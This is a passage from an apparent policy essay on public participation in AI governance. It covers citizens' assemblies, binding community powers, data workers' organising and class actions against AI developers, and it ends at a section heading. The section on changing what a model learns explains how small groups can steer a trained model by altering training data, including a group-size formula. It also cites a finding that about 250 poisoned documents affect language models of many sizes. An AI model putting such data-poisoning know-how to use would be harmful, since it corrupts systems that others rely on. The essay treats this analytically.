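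Ireland's citizens' assembly is often cited as a success. In 2017 it recommended allowing abortion, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate was less successful. President Emmanuel Macron promised to submit its proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and the government weakened or delayed many others. In 2021 the convention's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

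Canada has held assemblies on a subject closer to AI. The Canadian Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson and more transparency about algorithmic decisions, according to *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a collection of essays from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The government included a regulator and an ombudsperson in its 2024 bill on online harms, but the bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025. It is hard to know how much the assemblies influenced the bill, since experts had recommended similar measures.

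These cases suggest that an assembly has the most effect when a government has already promised a next step, as in Ireland, where a referendum followed. They are less useful as a guide to how AI developers would respond, because a minister who ignores an assembly may have to explain this to voters, while the head of a company answers only to shareholders and perhaps customers.

### Competence, speed and mandate

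Many disputed decisions about AI are not technical, which partly answers critics who doubt that people chosen at random can understand AI well enough to govern it. An engineer can calculate how many honest claimants a fraud model will wrongly flag at each threshold, but is no better qualified than anyone else to say how many are acceptable. Randomly chosen people would still be a poor choice for technical work such as designing a safety test.

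Assembly members depend on whoever chooses the experts and prepares the evidence, and this matters more if AI systems summarise the discussion. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, warns that democratic institutions still lack the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation. A company that supplied the summarising software could influence the result unnoticed, and perhaps unintentionally.

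A more serious objection is that an assembly may take several months, while AI companies release new models every few months. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, replies that deliberation may slow decisions "just enough" to make them legitimate and safer. An assembly could also meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do during one.

The objection that assemblies are too slow seems weak for specifications. Anthropic published an earlier constitution in May 2023 and its successor in January 2026, which left plenty of time for an assembly. The objection is stronger for deployment decisions, such as whether to withdraw a model that has just started to produce dangerous answers in one language.

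The hardest objection is that nobody voted for the members of an assembly, so it isn't obvious why anyone else should accept what they decide. Supporters answer that a lottery gives everyone an equal chance of selection and lets people take turns making decisions. In Ireland the assembly only advised, and voters then decided in a referendum. A global assembly would have no global electorate to confirm its decisions. Support from the United Nations might not help much in the United States, where only 20 per cent of people in Anthropic's survey trusted international bodies to make decisions about AI.

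Affected groups have a particular reason to worry about the mandate. If an assembly recommends the fraud checks, the claimants cannot remove its members, and the developer can say that it consulted the public. The claimants might have been better off without the assembly, because they could then have complained that the developer had consulted nobody.

### Amodei's answer on voters

In an interview broadcast in November 2025, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Fortune, 2025). He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he supported regulation. A year later, *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026) discussed the exchange under a headline about why voters don't need to decide.

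Amodei did not quite make that argument in his own statements in November 2026. On 25 November he rejected a report that he wanted people to give up their free will to AI. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (reported in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Five days later he published five principles for AI legislation and warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (reported in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

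He seems to think that elected governments should set limits on what companies do, and that voters should act through those governments rather than decide directly. Most democracies regulate other dangerous technologies this way, and few people think voters should approve each new drug or aircraft.

Lovely replies that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone. He also points out that in September 2026 Amodei called joint oversight by democratic governments "the work of years", but has also written that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027.

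Amodei's November statement is also hard to reconcile with what he said in February. If society should not give up legitimacy for efficiency, the slowness of legislatures is a weak reason to keep them out of Claude's constitution. He could answer that a constitution is a company's own document and that laws should set its outer limits. But the United States has passed few such laws, so for now Anthropic decides most of what the constitution contains.

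## Giving affected communities binding powers over a system

A *binding power* is a right to decide, veto or suspend that the developer or the organisation using the system cannot override at will. Anthropic and OpenAI asked samples of the public how their models should behave, but kept the right to ignore the answers. Very few communities have a binding power over an AI system, and most proposals for giving them one are untested. American city laws on police surveillance come closest to a working example.

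### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government on citizen participation, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* in 1969, when American cities were rebuilding poor neighbourhoods and saying they involved residents. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials use meetings to win people over or correct their attitudes. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people can speak but officials still decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give residents power over the outcome.

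The table applies a shorter version of the ladder to a welfare agency's fraud model.

| Claimants are | What they get | If officials disagree with them |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | A notice that a model scores their claims | Officials carry on |
| Consulted | A hearing on which errors do the most harm | Officials carry on, perhaps after a written reply |
| Sharing the decision | Half the votes on the threshold for stopping payments | The threshold stays as it is until both sides agree |
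| In control | The right to set the threshold or withdraw the model | The claimants' decision stands |

A group can lose power over decisions even if its legal rights look the same. Maharashtra's porters went from sharing in decisions to being consulted at best when one-person boards replaced full boards.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used a similar scale to review 80 research articles about AI projects that involved outsiders. Its four levels are consulting people, including them in discussion of set options, collaborating with them on the design, and letting them own the process. Most projects only consulted people. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, such as how the system explains its results, but only eight let them influence the model, such as the threshold for a decision. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects.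 Sixty-eight projects collected people's preferences through methods such as surveys and interviews, 57 of them only once.

No project in the review let participants reject AI altogether. This is partly because the review sampled published articles about designing AI systems, and a team that dropped its system after talking to people would probably not have published one. But in 12 interviews, researchers from these projects also described employers and funders who would discuss how to use AI but not whether to use it. The review doesn't claim that every project should hand over ownership, and taxpayers' stake in a fraud model is a good reason not to do so there.

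No later count seems to be directly comparable. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, classified 37 projects on the same scale, but chose them for variety, so they don't show what is typical. Even in this varied group, 24 projects involved people who use a system to make decisions and only 14 involved the people those decisions are about, according to the paper's appendix. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) found more sharing of power in a neighbouring field: of 59 papers that imagined future technologies, 21 consulted participants and 17 collaborated with them. Researchers may share control more readily there because they give up little when the system is imaginary.

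### Why general-purpose models are harder to influence

A welfare agency can change its fraud model to suit its own claimants, but the developer of a *foundation model*, a large model that other organisations adapt for many purposes, would have to satisfy people all over the world who want different things. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting limit on communities' influence the "participatory ceiling".

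They blame this ceiling partly on corporate control. Developers answer to shareholders, are rarely liable for what their customers do with a model, and expose themselves to criticism if they work with advocacy groups. But the ceiling would remain even if a charity or government ran the model, because people know most about their own circumstances and a general model needs rules that work everywhere. A teacher can judge the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but she has much less basis for telling a developer whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

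Suresh and colleagues therefore want participation at two further levels. In a hypothetical example from health care, patient organisations could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, and use them to improve and check a shared model for transcribing appointments. Patients and staff at each hospital would then decide whether to use the model, which gives them the right to refuse that was missing from all 80 projects in the 2023 review.

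Later work has mostly accepted the ceiling. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) think no community process can realistically overcome the cost of training a foundation model, so they concentrate on systems that others build on top of one. This approach is practical, but those systems inherit the underlying model's faults. The approach also does little for a woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake image, because no hospital or agency is making a decision she could take part in.

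*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) combined models from many contributors and found that performance improved as the number rose from 8 to 32. With 32, the combined system matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B, a far larger model from 2024, in most settings, though it didn't consistently match the best systems of 2026. But contributors must be able to train a model, which rules out most dispersed groups.

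Helping to judge a model requires less expertise. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), community members helped write the criteria for assessing how image models depict objects from their culture. Speakers of a small language could do the same for a chatbot's grammar and idioms. But the developer can still release a model that fails these criteria unless somebody makes meeting them a condition of release.

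### The Participation Ledger

A buyer can impose such a condition. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation in city projects has to start when the city commissions and buys a system, because people can change little once others have fixed its goals and data. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, February 2026) proposes a tool for this, the Participation Ledger, a shared record of what people contributed to a system, on what terms, and what changed as a result.

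Contributions can be prompts, labels, reasons given in a workshop or reports of harm. The record of each contribution includes the contributor's role, consent, pay and limits on reuse. For example, a resident could let the city use her prompt to test a model but not to train one. Engineers who change the system must cite the contributions that led to the change and attach a test that anyone can repeat on later versions.

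Suppose residents at a planning workshop notice that an image generator draws a waterfront without a continuous wheelchair path. A facilitator records the complaint, and engineers change the model's instructions and add a test with fixed prompts and a scoring guide written by the residents. If the next version of the model fails the test, a community "steward", who may be the facilitator, can issue a "Capability Voucher" that pauses image generation until the engineers fix the fault.

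Participants might receive a fee at the start, such as the 50 Canadian dollars in a sample entry. They could also earn "Participation Credits" whenever their test catches a fault or someone reuses their work. Unlike a one-off workshop fee, the credits would reward people for the continuing value of their contributions. But the organisation that adopts the ledger decides what a credit is worth. People might also submit useless tests to collect credits, so Mushkani suggests caps and quality checks.

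The voucher is binding only if the organisation using the system has agreed to obey it. Mushkani's model clause for purchase contracts puts a supplier in breach if it fails to hand over the ledger in the agreed format. The supplier must also report any active vouchers and whether they are being enforced, but the clause doesn't make ignoring one a breach. Because the contract would be between the city and the supplier, residents would depend on the city to enforce it. To give residents binding power, the contract would have to require the function to be blocked while a voucher is active and let the steward go to court.

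Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public system. Mushkani checked that sample entries fitted the format and compared the ledger's requirements with the published documents of four urban planning projects, including some that Mushkani had worked on. Only one project stated its terms for paying participants, and none fully traced a contribution to a specific change. These projects took participation seriously, so records of ordinary public purchases are probably even less complete.

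### Community data licences

A community that produces its own data can set conditions on how others use it. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of labelled Māori speech in ten days and used it to build speech recognition. It regards itself as the guardian of the recordings, and its licence requires any use of them to benefit Māori. Its strongest protection is that it holds the recordings and can refuse access before anyone misuses them. It has no such control over Māori speech elsewhere online, some of which OpenAI used to train Whisper, a speech recognition model released in 2022.

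Organisations that publish their data have to rely on the licence alone to control how it is used. For *Terms of Care*, Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026) helped three disability organisations write licences for collections of photographs. The collections, of 400 photographs each, were meant to improve how AI systems portray people with dwarfism or impaired vision. Each organisation's project lead gave a 90-minute interview, attended a 90-minute class on licensing and then spent an hour choosing clauses.

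All three started from a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and obliges anyone who adapts the data to share the result on the same terms. They then added their own conditions:

- A Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments banned any alteration of the photographs, because people had turned earlier images of disabled people into jokes.
- Another allowed most uses, but banned facial recognition and military or police applications.
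- An organisation for people with dwarfism banned all use by drug companies and the entertainment industry, including for wrestling and circus acts. Its members did not want their photographs used to sell treatments that would "change" them.

Some of these terms may be hard to enforce. The Kenyan ban on alterations, for instance, seems to contradict the underlying licence, which lets anyone adapt the material. If a company breaks the terms, the organisation can complain to the website that hosts the data or sue, possibly in another country. But it first has to discover the breach, and 400 photographs are hard to trace once a developer has mixed them with millions of others. The Kenyan project lead asked whether the terms were "just suggestions in the hope" that users would respect them. The study found that organisations could write licences that reflected their values, but didn't test whether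 anyone obeys them.

The organisations' choice was also limited to the conditions for publication, because they had received funding under contracts that called for them to publish the photographs. The lead of the dwarfism organisation explored whether people could be required to ask permission before getting the data, which would have been closer to Te Hiku's approach.

### Approval laws for police surveillance

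By 2021, 25 American jurisdictions had passed a version of a law called Community Control Over Police Surveillance. Oakland, California, has one of the strongest. It grew out of protests against a surveillance centre at the city's port, which led the city to create a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. The police cannot acquire surveillance technology until the commission has reviewed it and the city council has approved it. The council must find that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. The city must also report on the technology every year.

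*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) describes this as a binding power to say no. The council has that power, but the commission only makes recommendations, which the council must consider and may reject. On Arnstein's ladder, residents have a strong form of consultation, while politicians they can vote out make the final decision. This is still much more than most affected groups have, because the police can't lawfully skip the process.

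There seems to be no public tally of how many requests Oakland's council has approved and refused. The city records how many acquisitions were reviewed, but that number doesn't show how often the commission changed the outcome. The council has used its power to refuse at least once, in 2019, when it banned city departments from using facial recognition.

The police have not always followed the law. In 2021 the privacy group Secure Justice sued, claiming that the police and the city attorney's office had withheld documents the commission had requested. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue the documents. Outsiders could sue over a breach, which neither the ledger nor its model clause guarantees, but they needed the time and money to do it.

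Detroit's law is weaker. The police there signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval, and the council extended it in 2020 despite years of protest. A 2021 law requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police deploy new surveillance technology. But it exempts "exigent circumstances", which the police define themselves and the council can approve in a closed session. Tawana Petty, a leading campaigner against the system, warned that repeated extensions could cancel out the rule. The exception resembles section 6A of the porters' law, which also let officials avoid a right without abolishing it.

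### Do agencies record only what fits their forms?

Pandey and Saxena (October 2026) use these cases in a wider argument about why public agencies so often consult people and then change little, a problem they call the "legibility trap". An agency has to show that it consulted people, so it counts meetings and sorts comments into categories it chose in advance. Those categories have room for suggestions about data security or accuracy but not for the demand to drop the system. The agency can then produce an honest record of participation that leaves out the most serious objections.

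Researchers studied 22 documents from Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. Allegheny described community engagement as a priority and reported six meetings about the project. But the participants named in an evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents listed families whose data went into the model as participants. Ethics reviewers found it "hard to conceive" of an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool. They did not consider whether signs of poverty should count as signs of danger to a child, the objection families had raised in separate research.

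The Allegheny case is convincing, but the Detroit case fits the theory less well. One councillor justified his vote by saying that crime victims wanted the police to have every available tool. He may have understood Petty's objection that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents, and disagreed with it. Pandey and Saxena also take their account of that vote from a local radio station, so it can't show what the council's minutes left out.

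The case for standard procedures is also strong. Without them, an agency can forget a promise when staff leave or a supplier updates the model, and a new claimant has no way to find out what earlier claimants won. Standard records also let people check results. In Allegheny, a study of screening decisions found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between Black and white children, which staff reduced to 9 per cent by using their own judgement. In Oakland, volunteers complained that they had too few documents.

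Pandey and Saxena reply that more detailed records only filter out dissent more efficiently. Yet they also recommend that agencies publicly document demands not to deploy a system, which would itself be a useful addition to the records. An agency could be required to ask people whether it should use the model at all, publish the answers and respond to each main reason for refusing. It might still go ahead, but a court, journalist or council could then see which objections it had overruled.

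They argue more persuasively that records can't replace outside authority. Oakland's residents did better because the law gave the commission a role before any consultation began, and because the commission was independent of the police. The Participation Ledger could help such a body a great deal. But if an agency adopted the ledger without giving anyone outside the agency the power to stop a system, the main effect would be better records of its consultations.

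### What participation costs

Participation takes time, and the people with the least time often have the most at stake. After years of campaigning in Detroit, Petty said she was "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena argue that asking people how a system harms them, and then repeatedly giving no real answer, is itself a harm, separate from anything the system does. Whether or not their full theory is right, the practical problem is that people stop coming.

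Organisations bear costs too. The five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that community groups need money for staff and coordination as well as for participants, and that funders rarely pay to maintain a system once it is built. Three of them had built tools for non-profits, but the tools fell out of use after the researchers handed them over. Fees from the agency help, but they can make a group dependent on the agency, much as SWaCH depends on its grant from the city of Pune.

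### Who speaks for the community

Individuals are hard to reach, so researchers and agencies usually go through organisations. Kim and colleagues found that this was the most common way to recruit participants. It saves time, but an organisation may not share the views of the people it is supposed to represent. Allegheny County counted service providers as part of the community, although a provider that depends on county contracts may not want the same things as a family under investigation.

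In the disability study, the three project leads had the final say over the photographs, and one of them did not belong to the community their organisation represented. The lead of the dwarfism organisation worried about leading the community "astray". That organisation has an elected board, but long-standing families have extra influence. Members complained about its support for Black Lives Matter, and the dispute led it to put some of them on probation. A ban on use by drug companies might well divide the members too, since some people with dwarfism may want research into treatments. Choksi and colleagues did not observe any wider debate among members about the licences.

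The problem becomes more serious as a community's power grows. A charity's bad advice can be ignored, but a steward with a voucher could switch off a service that other residents rely on. Mushkani requires the ledger to state whether a contributor is a resident or an intermediary, which helps outsiders spot an unrepresentative process, but doesn't say how residents would choose or remove a steward. Membership-based organisations such as the waste pickers' union in Pune solve this with dues and elections, but benefit claimants and people shown in fake images rarely have such an organisation.

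Dispersed groups may have no one to represent them except an unelected advocate. It would make sense for an advocate's powers to depend on how clearly the group has authorised it. An advocacy group for benefit claimants, for example, could have the right to see test results and to pause new fraud checks for 30 days while an independent reviewer looks into a complaint, with benefits still paid in the meantime. A permanent veto would need stronger backing, such as a vote among claimants, which the benefits agency could organise because it already has their addresses.

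## Pressure from outside: withheld work, withheld data and lawsuits

A benefits agency is unlikely to give claimants a veto over its fraud model unless refusing would leave the agency worse off. *Leverage* is the ability to make a decision-maker worse off for refusing to negotiate. Maharashtra's porters and Pune's waste pickers had leverage because others depended on their work.

A tactic's leverage depends on what the decision-maker stands to lose, how many people must take part, and how easily others can undercut them.

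| Tactic | What the decision-maker can lose | How many people it takes | How others can undercut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing work | Output, and time spent finding replacements | Most of those able to do the job | By taking the refused tasks, perhaps in another country |
| Withholding or altering data | Accuracy, or control over what a model learns | Many to withhold, sometimes few to alter | By supplying ordinary data or pursuing an opposite aim |
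| A class action | Money | A few plaintiffs and a willing lawyer | By accepting contracts that rule out joint claims |
| Opposing a building site | Time and a particular location | Enough residents to sway a council | By offering land in another town |

Not every group can use every tactic. Benefit claimants have no labour to withhold, and the benefits agency can demand their data as a condition of payment. Speakers of a small language can refuse to supply recordings, as Te Hiku Media did, but a developer loses little if it never gave their language much priority.

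### Turkopticon and Amazon

In 2005 Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, a website where clients post small tasks, such as transcribing audio or sorting data for machine learning, and pay workers for each one. Amazon classes the workers as independent contractors, so American minimum wage law does not cover them. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025) tells the history of the review site that Irani and Six Silberman founded for these workers in 2009. The site let workers warn one another about clients who paid badly or didn't answer messages, and the reviews appeared as workers browsed for tasks. At its peak, 20,000 workers a month used it.

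The reviews helped individual workers avoid bad clients, but after ten years Amazon had not changed the policies behind the workers' complaints. The site may have saved Amazon money, because volunteers did some of the work of protecting people on its platform. A client with bad reviews might lose workers, but Amazon could still earn fees from other clients.

In 2019 the founders used a grant to turn the site into a workers' organisation. They invited everyone who had contributed a review to a series of workshops, and 40 workers took part. Some of them formed a committee in which only Mechanical Turk workers could vote on key decisions. Software engineers from the Tech Workers Coalition maintained the site under the committee's direction, and the committee asked better-paid technology workers for regular donations. Workers weren't paid for the time they spent organising, a cost that Olson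 expected to stop such groups from forming. The donations covered part of it.

The committee surveyed workers in 2020 and chose a grievance that nearly all of them shared. A client could reject a large batch of finished work, keep it and pay nothing. Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, which determines what other tasks the worker can get.

Suppose two workers each have 80 tasks rejected in a day. The first has 100,000 approved tasks, so her rating stays above 99.9 per cent. The second has only 1,000, so her rating falls from 100 to about 92.6 per cent. If most clients require at least 95 per cent, the second worker loses most of her work.

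In a 2021 petition, the committee asked Amazon to limit how many of one client's rejections could count against a worker, for example to ten a day. That limit would have left the second worker at 99 per cent. The committee accepted that clients should be able to reject bad work, which made the petition easier for fair clients to support. It also asked Amazon to consult the workers' online forums.

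A few thousand people signed, and Amazon staff met the committee. At the last meeting the committee brought a worker whose rating was too low for her to keep working on the site. According to Krista Pawlowski, one of the organisers, Amazon admitted that the rejections were unfair but said it could not remove them from workers' records. In 2022 a client called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks because of a coding error. Amazon acknowledged the mistake six months later but still refused to compensate anyone. The unpaid wages came to only about $700, which can hardly explain the refusal. Amazon may have worried more about having to pay compensation for every later complaint.

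Amazon made some smaller concessions. Its staff answer Turkopticon's questions about policy and receive a weekly report on clients who reject a lot of work, and the organisation has helped workers recover accounts that Amazon suspended by mistake. These concessions resemble the individual remedies under Karnataka's law, because a worker can get her account back while the rule that harmed her stays in place.

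Irani's account comes from a founder and leaves out details that might disadvantage organisers. But it describes a campaign that failed to win its main demands, so it probably doesn't exaggerate the results.

A strike would have put more pressure on Amazon than a petition, but it would have been hard to organise. Workers live in several countries, and some need any task they can get to repair their ratings. As independent contractors, they could also face antitrust claims if they agreed on a price. They also risked retaliation. One worker knew of a client who found out a colleague's real name and threatened to send the authorities after her because she had complained and left bad reviews.

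By 2024 much of the work had moved to other platforms, and Turkopticon decided to represent data workers everywhere. This made sense because a better rule at Amazon would do little for people who get their tasks from other companies.

### Data workers' associations in Kenya and elsewhere

Data workers in Nairobi often share a contractor's office, which makes it easier for them to meet. In 2019 Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts there for the contractor Sama, tried to organise his colleagues and lost his job. He sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on material for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. They wanted better pay and proper psychological care, because many of them had spent their days looking at killings and sexual abuse.

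More than 180 moderators also sued Meta and two contractors in 2023. They claimed that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that its replacement, Majorel, had refused to hire them because they had worked for Sama. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company that did not employ the moderators. Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024 and allowed the cases to go ahead. The ruling was important for workers hired through contractors because it meant that the company that ultimately decided what their work was for could have to answer in court.

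The Data Labelers Association, a separate group for people who prepare training data, started in Nairobi in early 2025 and had about 800 members later that year. It asked for fair pay, written contracts and mental health support. None of the Kenyan groups seems to have won a collective agreement with a developer.

The companies' main advantage is that they can move the work to another country. Meta's moderation moved to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits, and the labelling platform Remotasks closed in Kenya in 2024. In April 2025 moderators' unions from several countries met in Nairobi and formed a global alliance, partly to stop companies from using workers in one country to undercut those in another. The alliance can prevent this only if workers in the next country are already organised when the contract arrives.

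Developers can also replace moderators with software. TikTok staff in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 over plans to replace their team of about 150 with AI and outside contractors. Their union asked for severance of three years' salary and longer notice periods. A strike puts less pressure on an employer that already plans to replace the strikers, although the company may still need them during the changeover.

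Research can help organisers compare conditions across borders. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues) describes the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which 25 data workers from countries including Kenya, Syria and Venezuela investigated their own workplaces between 2023 and 2025. The project paid them for their time, and they produced 21 works, including reports, comics and documentaries, on subjects such as unpaid wages and the psychological effects of the job. The researchers recruited only workers who were already involved in organising, because they wanted people with the knowledge and contacts to handle the risks. That was a responsible choice, but it makes the project less informative about workers who have nobody to organise with.

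### Changing what a model learns

People also supply data as customers, freelancers and members of the public. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes three ways they can use this data as leverage: withholding it, supplying misleading data, and deliberately giving data to a company they prefer.

Withholding data usually works only if a great many people do it. A recommendation system trained on 900,000 people's ratings is probably almost as good as one trained on a million. Companies can also often use data from people who keep sharing it to guess the tastes or habits of similar people who have stopped. So people can undercut a data strike without meaning to or even knowing about it.

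Changing data can take far fewer people, at least in theory. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, imagined a group whose members all alter their own data in the same way before a company trains a model on it. For example, freelancers might add the same harmless mark to their résumés, and they would succeed if the platform's software learned to assign a particular skill to résumés with that mark.

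The researchers corrected part of their analysis in 2024, as Hardt and colleagues note, concerning companies whose models are less than optimal. For a company with the best possible model of its data, the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the result in this form:

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

Here α is the share of the population that takes part, and *S*(α) is the probability that the model gives the desired answer when its input contains the mark. The symbol ξ (xi) is the share of unaltered data that contains the mark anyway. The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, so the group may do better.

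Suppose 200,000 freelancers use a platform and one ordinary résumé in 1,000 already contains the mark. If 2,000 people take part, α is 1 per cent, and the chance of success is at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90 per cent. With 400 people this guarantee falls to about 50 per cent, and with 200 it is almost zero. But if only one ordinary résumé in 100,000 contained the mark, 200 people would have a guarantee of 99 per cent. A small group can therefore succeed if few other résumés contain the mark.

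Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelance platform. They trained a language model on 25,000 of them to recognise up to ten computing skills, tested it on the rest, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times under different conditions. They could reliably control the model's answers by changing both the text and the skill label of fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5 per cent of the training data.

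Freelancers can edit their résumés but often cannot change the label a platform attaches to them. When the researchers changed only the text, they had to alter about 10 per cent of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1 to 5 per cent of the whole set. The model then included the skill among its answers but did not consistently rank it first. No freelancers took part in the experiment, and no company was trying to detect the changes.

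How much the group gains from a correct prediction also depends on how the company responds to it. If the platform promotes people with the skill and promotion adds $100 a month to their income, a 90 per cent success rate is worth about $90 a month on average to each of them. They gain nothing if the platform ignores the prediction when it sets pay.

### Free riders and rival groups

The theory doesn't remove Olson's problem. Let *c* be the burden of joining, on a scale where complete success is worth 1, and γ (gamma) the share of the benefit that people get without joining. Joining is then worthwhile only if the group's success rate, *S*(α), is greater than *c* / (1 − γ). If *c* is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, the success rate must exceed 40 per cent. If outsiders get 90 per cent of the benefit, it must exceed 200 per cent, which is impossible.

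A mark on a résumé helps mainly the people who use it, so it works as a selective incentive. But the group has to tell members what the mark is, and if the mark becomes widely known, outsiders can copy it and the platform can filter it out.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) made the theory more realistic in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*. They pointed out that members could not carry out some of the 2023 strategies and did not know the quantities in the formula. Members also face risks if the company objects, so they need to estimate their chances of success before acting. The paper showed how a group could do this by pooling its members' data. A larger group makes better estimates, so 1 per cent of a huge platform's users may have more influence than 1 per cent of a small platform's.

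The security study *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 malicious documents had a similar effect on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much clean text. Small groups may therefore be more powerful than a theory based on the percentage of altered data implies. But the study tested sabotage, which a criminal could carry out as well as a union, so developers have good reason to block altered data no matter who supplies it.

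Groups can also make each other less effective. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups that each wanted a different result. Each group succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time when it acted alone, but success could fall to nearly 25 per cent when both acted at once. In a second experiment, groups tried to move films up or down a recommendation list by changing their ratings. The size of a group mattered more than how similar its members were.

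*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extended the mathematics to any number of groups. Groups with the same aim reinforce each other, while equally large groups with opposite aims can cancel each other out. A group can calculate a guaranteed minimum for its effect without knowing anything about the others, though it gets a better one if it knows roughly what they are doing. The results held for models trained on artificial data and US census data.

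*Sync or Sink* (2025) examines groups whose members don't all follow the plan correctly, and finds a trade-off between recruiting more people and coordinating them well. An established union would have an advantage because it already has a way to reach members and agree on a plan.

Some privacy protections make this kind of action harder. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, usually by adding random noise. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) found that it can impede groups trying to influence a model trained this way, so a method that protects individual users can also reduce their collective influence over the company.

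In practice, people have mostly used simpler methods. *About the workshop*, a page for researchers in this field, lists DoorDash couriers' #DeclineNow campaign to raise pay by refusing orders, artists' coordinated "No AI Art" posts on the site DeviantArt, and the organised move of users from X to Bluesky, none of which required mathematics. #DeclineNow faced an old problem in labour organising, because couriers who needed the money could accept orders that others had refused.

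In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and other small producers of information appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies. Negotiating would be more useful than secretly altering data, because the two sides could agree on a price and conditions. But the representatives would need something to withhold, and developers already have much of what these producers have published.

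### Joining small claims in court

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. In the United States, a judge must first decide that the claims have enough in common. In most cases about money, everyone in the class is then bound by the result unless they opt out. The lawyers pay for the case in the hope of a large fee, usually taken from whatever they win. This solves much of Olson's problem, because members don't have to find one another or contribute anything.

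Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright. But he found that the exception did not cover downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. The next month he let the authors represent a class of copyright holders.

That decision exposed Anthropic to possible damages of $360 million to $72 billion. American law allows $750 to $150,000 for each work, depending partly on whether the copying was deliberate, and the class covered roughly 480,000 works. Within six weeks, Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

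The settlement works out at about $3,000 a book before legal fees, which authors often share with their publishers. The payment was for pirating the books, not for training on them. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to retrain its models or ask authors' permission in future. The authors gave up only their claims about past conduct. Anthropic had already begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. The case made using pirate libraries more expensive, and other developers have presumably noticed. But under Alsup's ruling, a developer can still buy one copy of a book and train on it without the author's consent.

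Other courts may be stricter. The Rio Times reports that another California judge also ruled for an AI company in June 2025 but said such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used case summaries to build a rival legal search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

The class was also much smaller than the group of people whose books Anthropic had copied. Among other conditions, it included only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time. A novelist who writes in a language with few speakers and publishes in their own country is unlikely to have registered. Class actions work best when existing records show who was harmed and by how much, and people who appear in fake images or data sets rarely have such records.

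Many platform workers cannot use class actions because their contracts require them to take disputes one by one to a private arbitrator. Thousands of couriers used this rule against DoorDash. In February 2020, Judge Alsup ordered the company to arbitrate with 5,010 of them individually, which meant about $1,900 in fees for each courier, or $9.5 million in total, before any case was heard. Companies have since rewritten many contracts so that arbitrators can handle such claims in batches. Drivers in the Netherlands sued to get the data they needed for later claims.

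### The suit to halt frontier development

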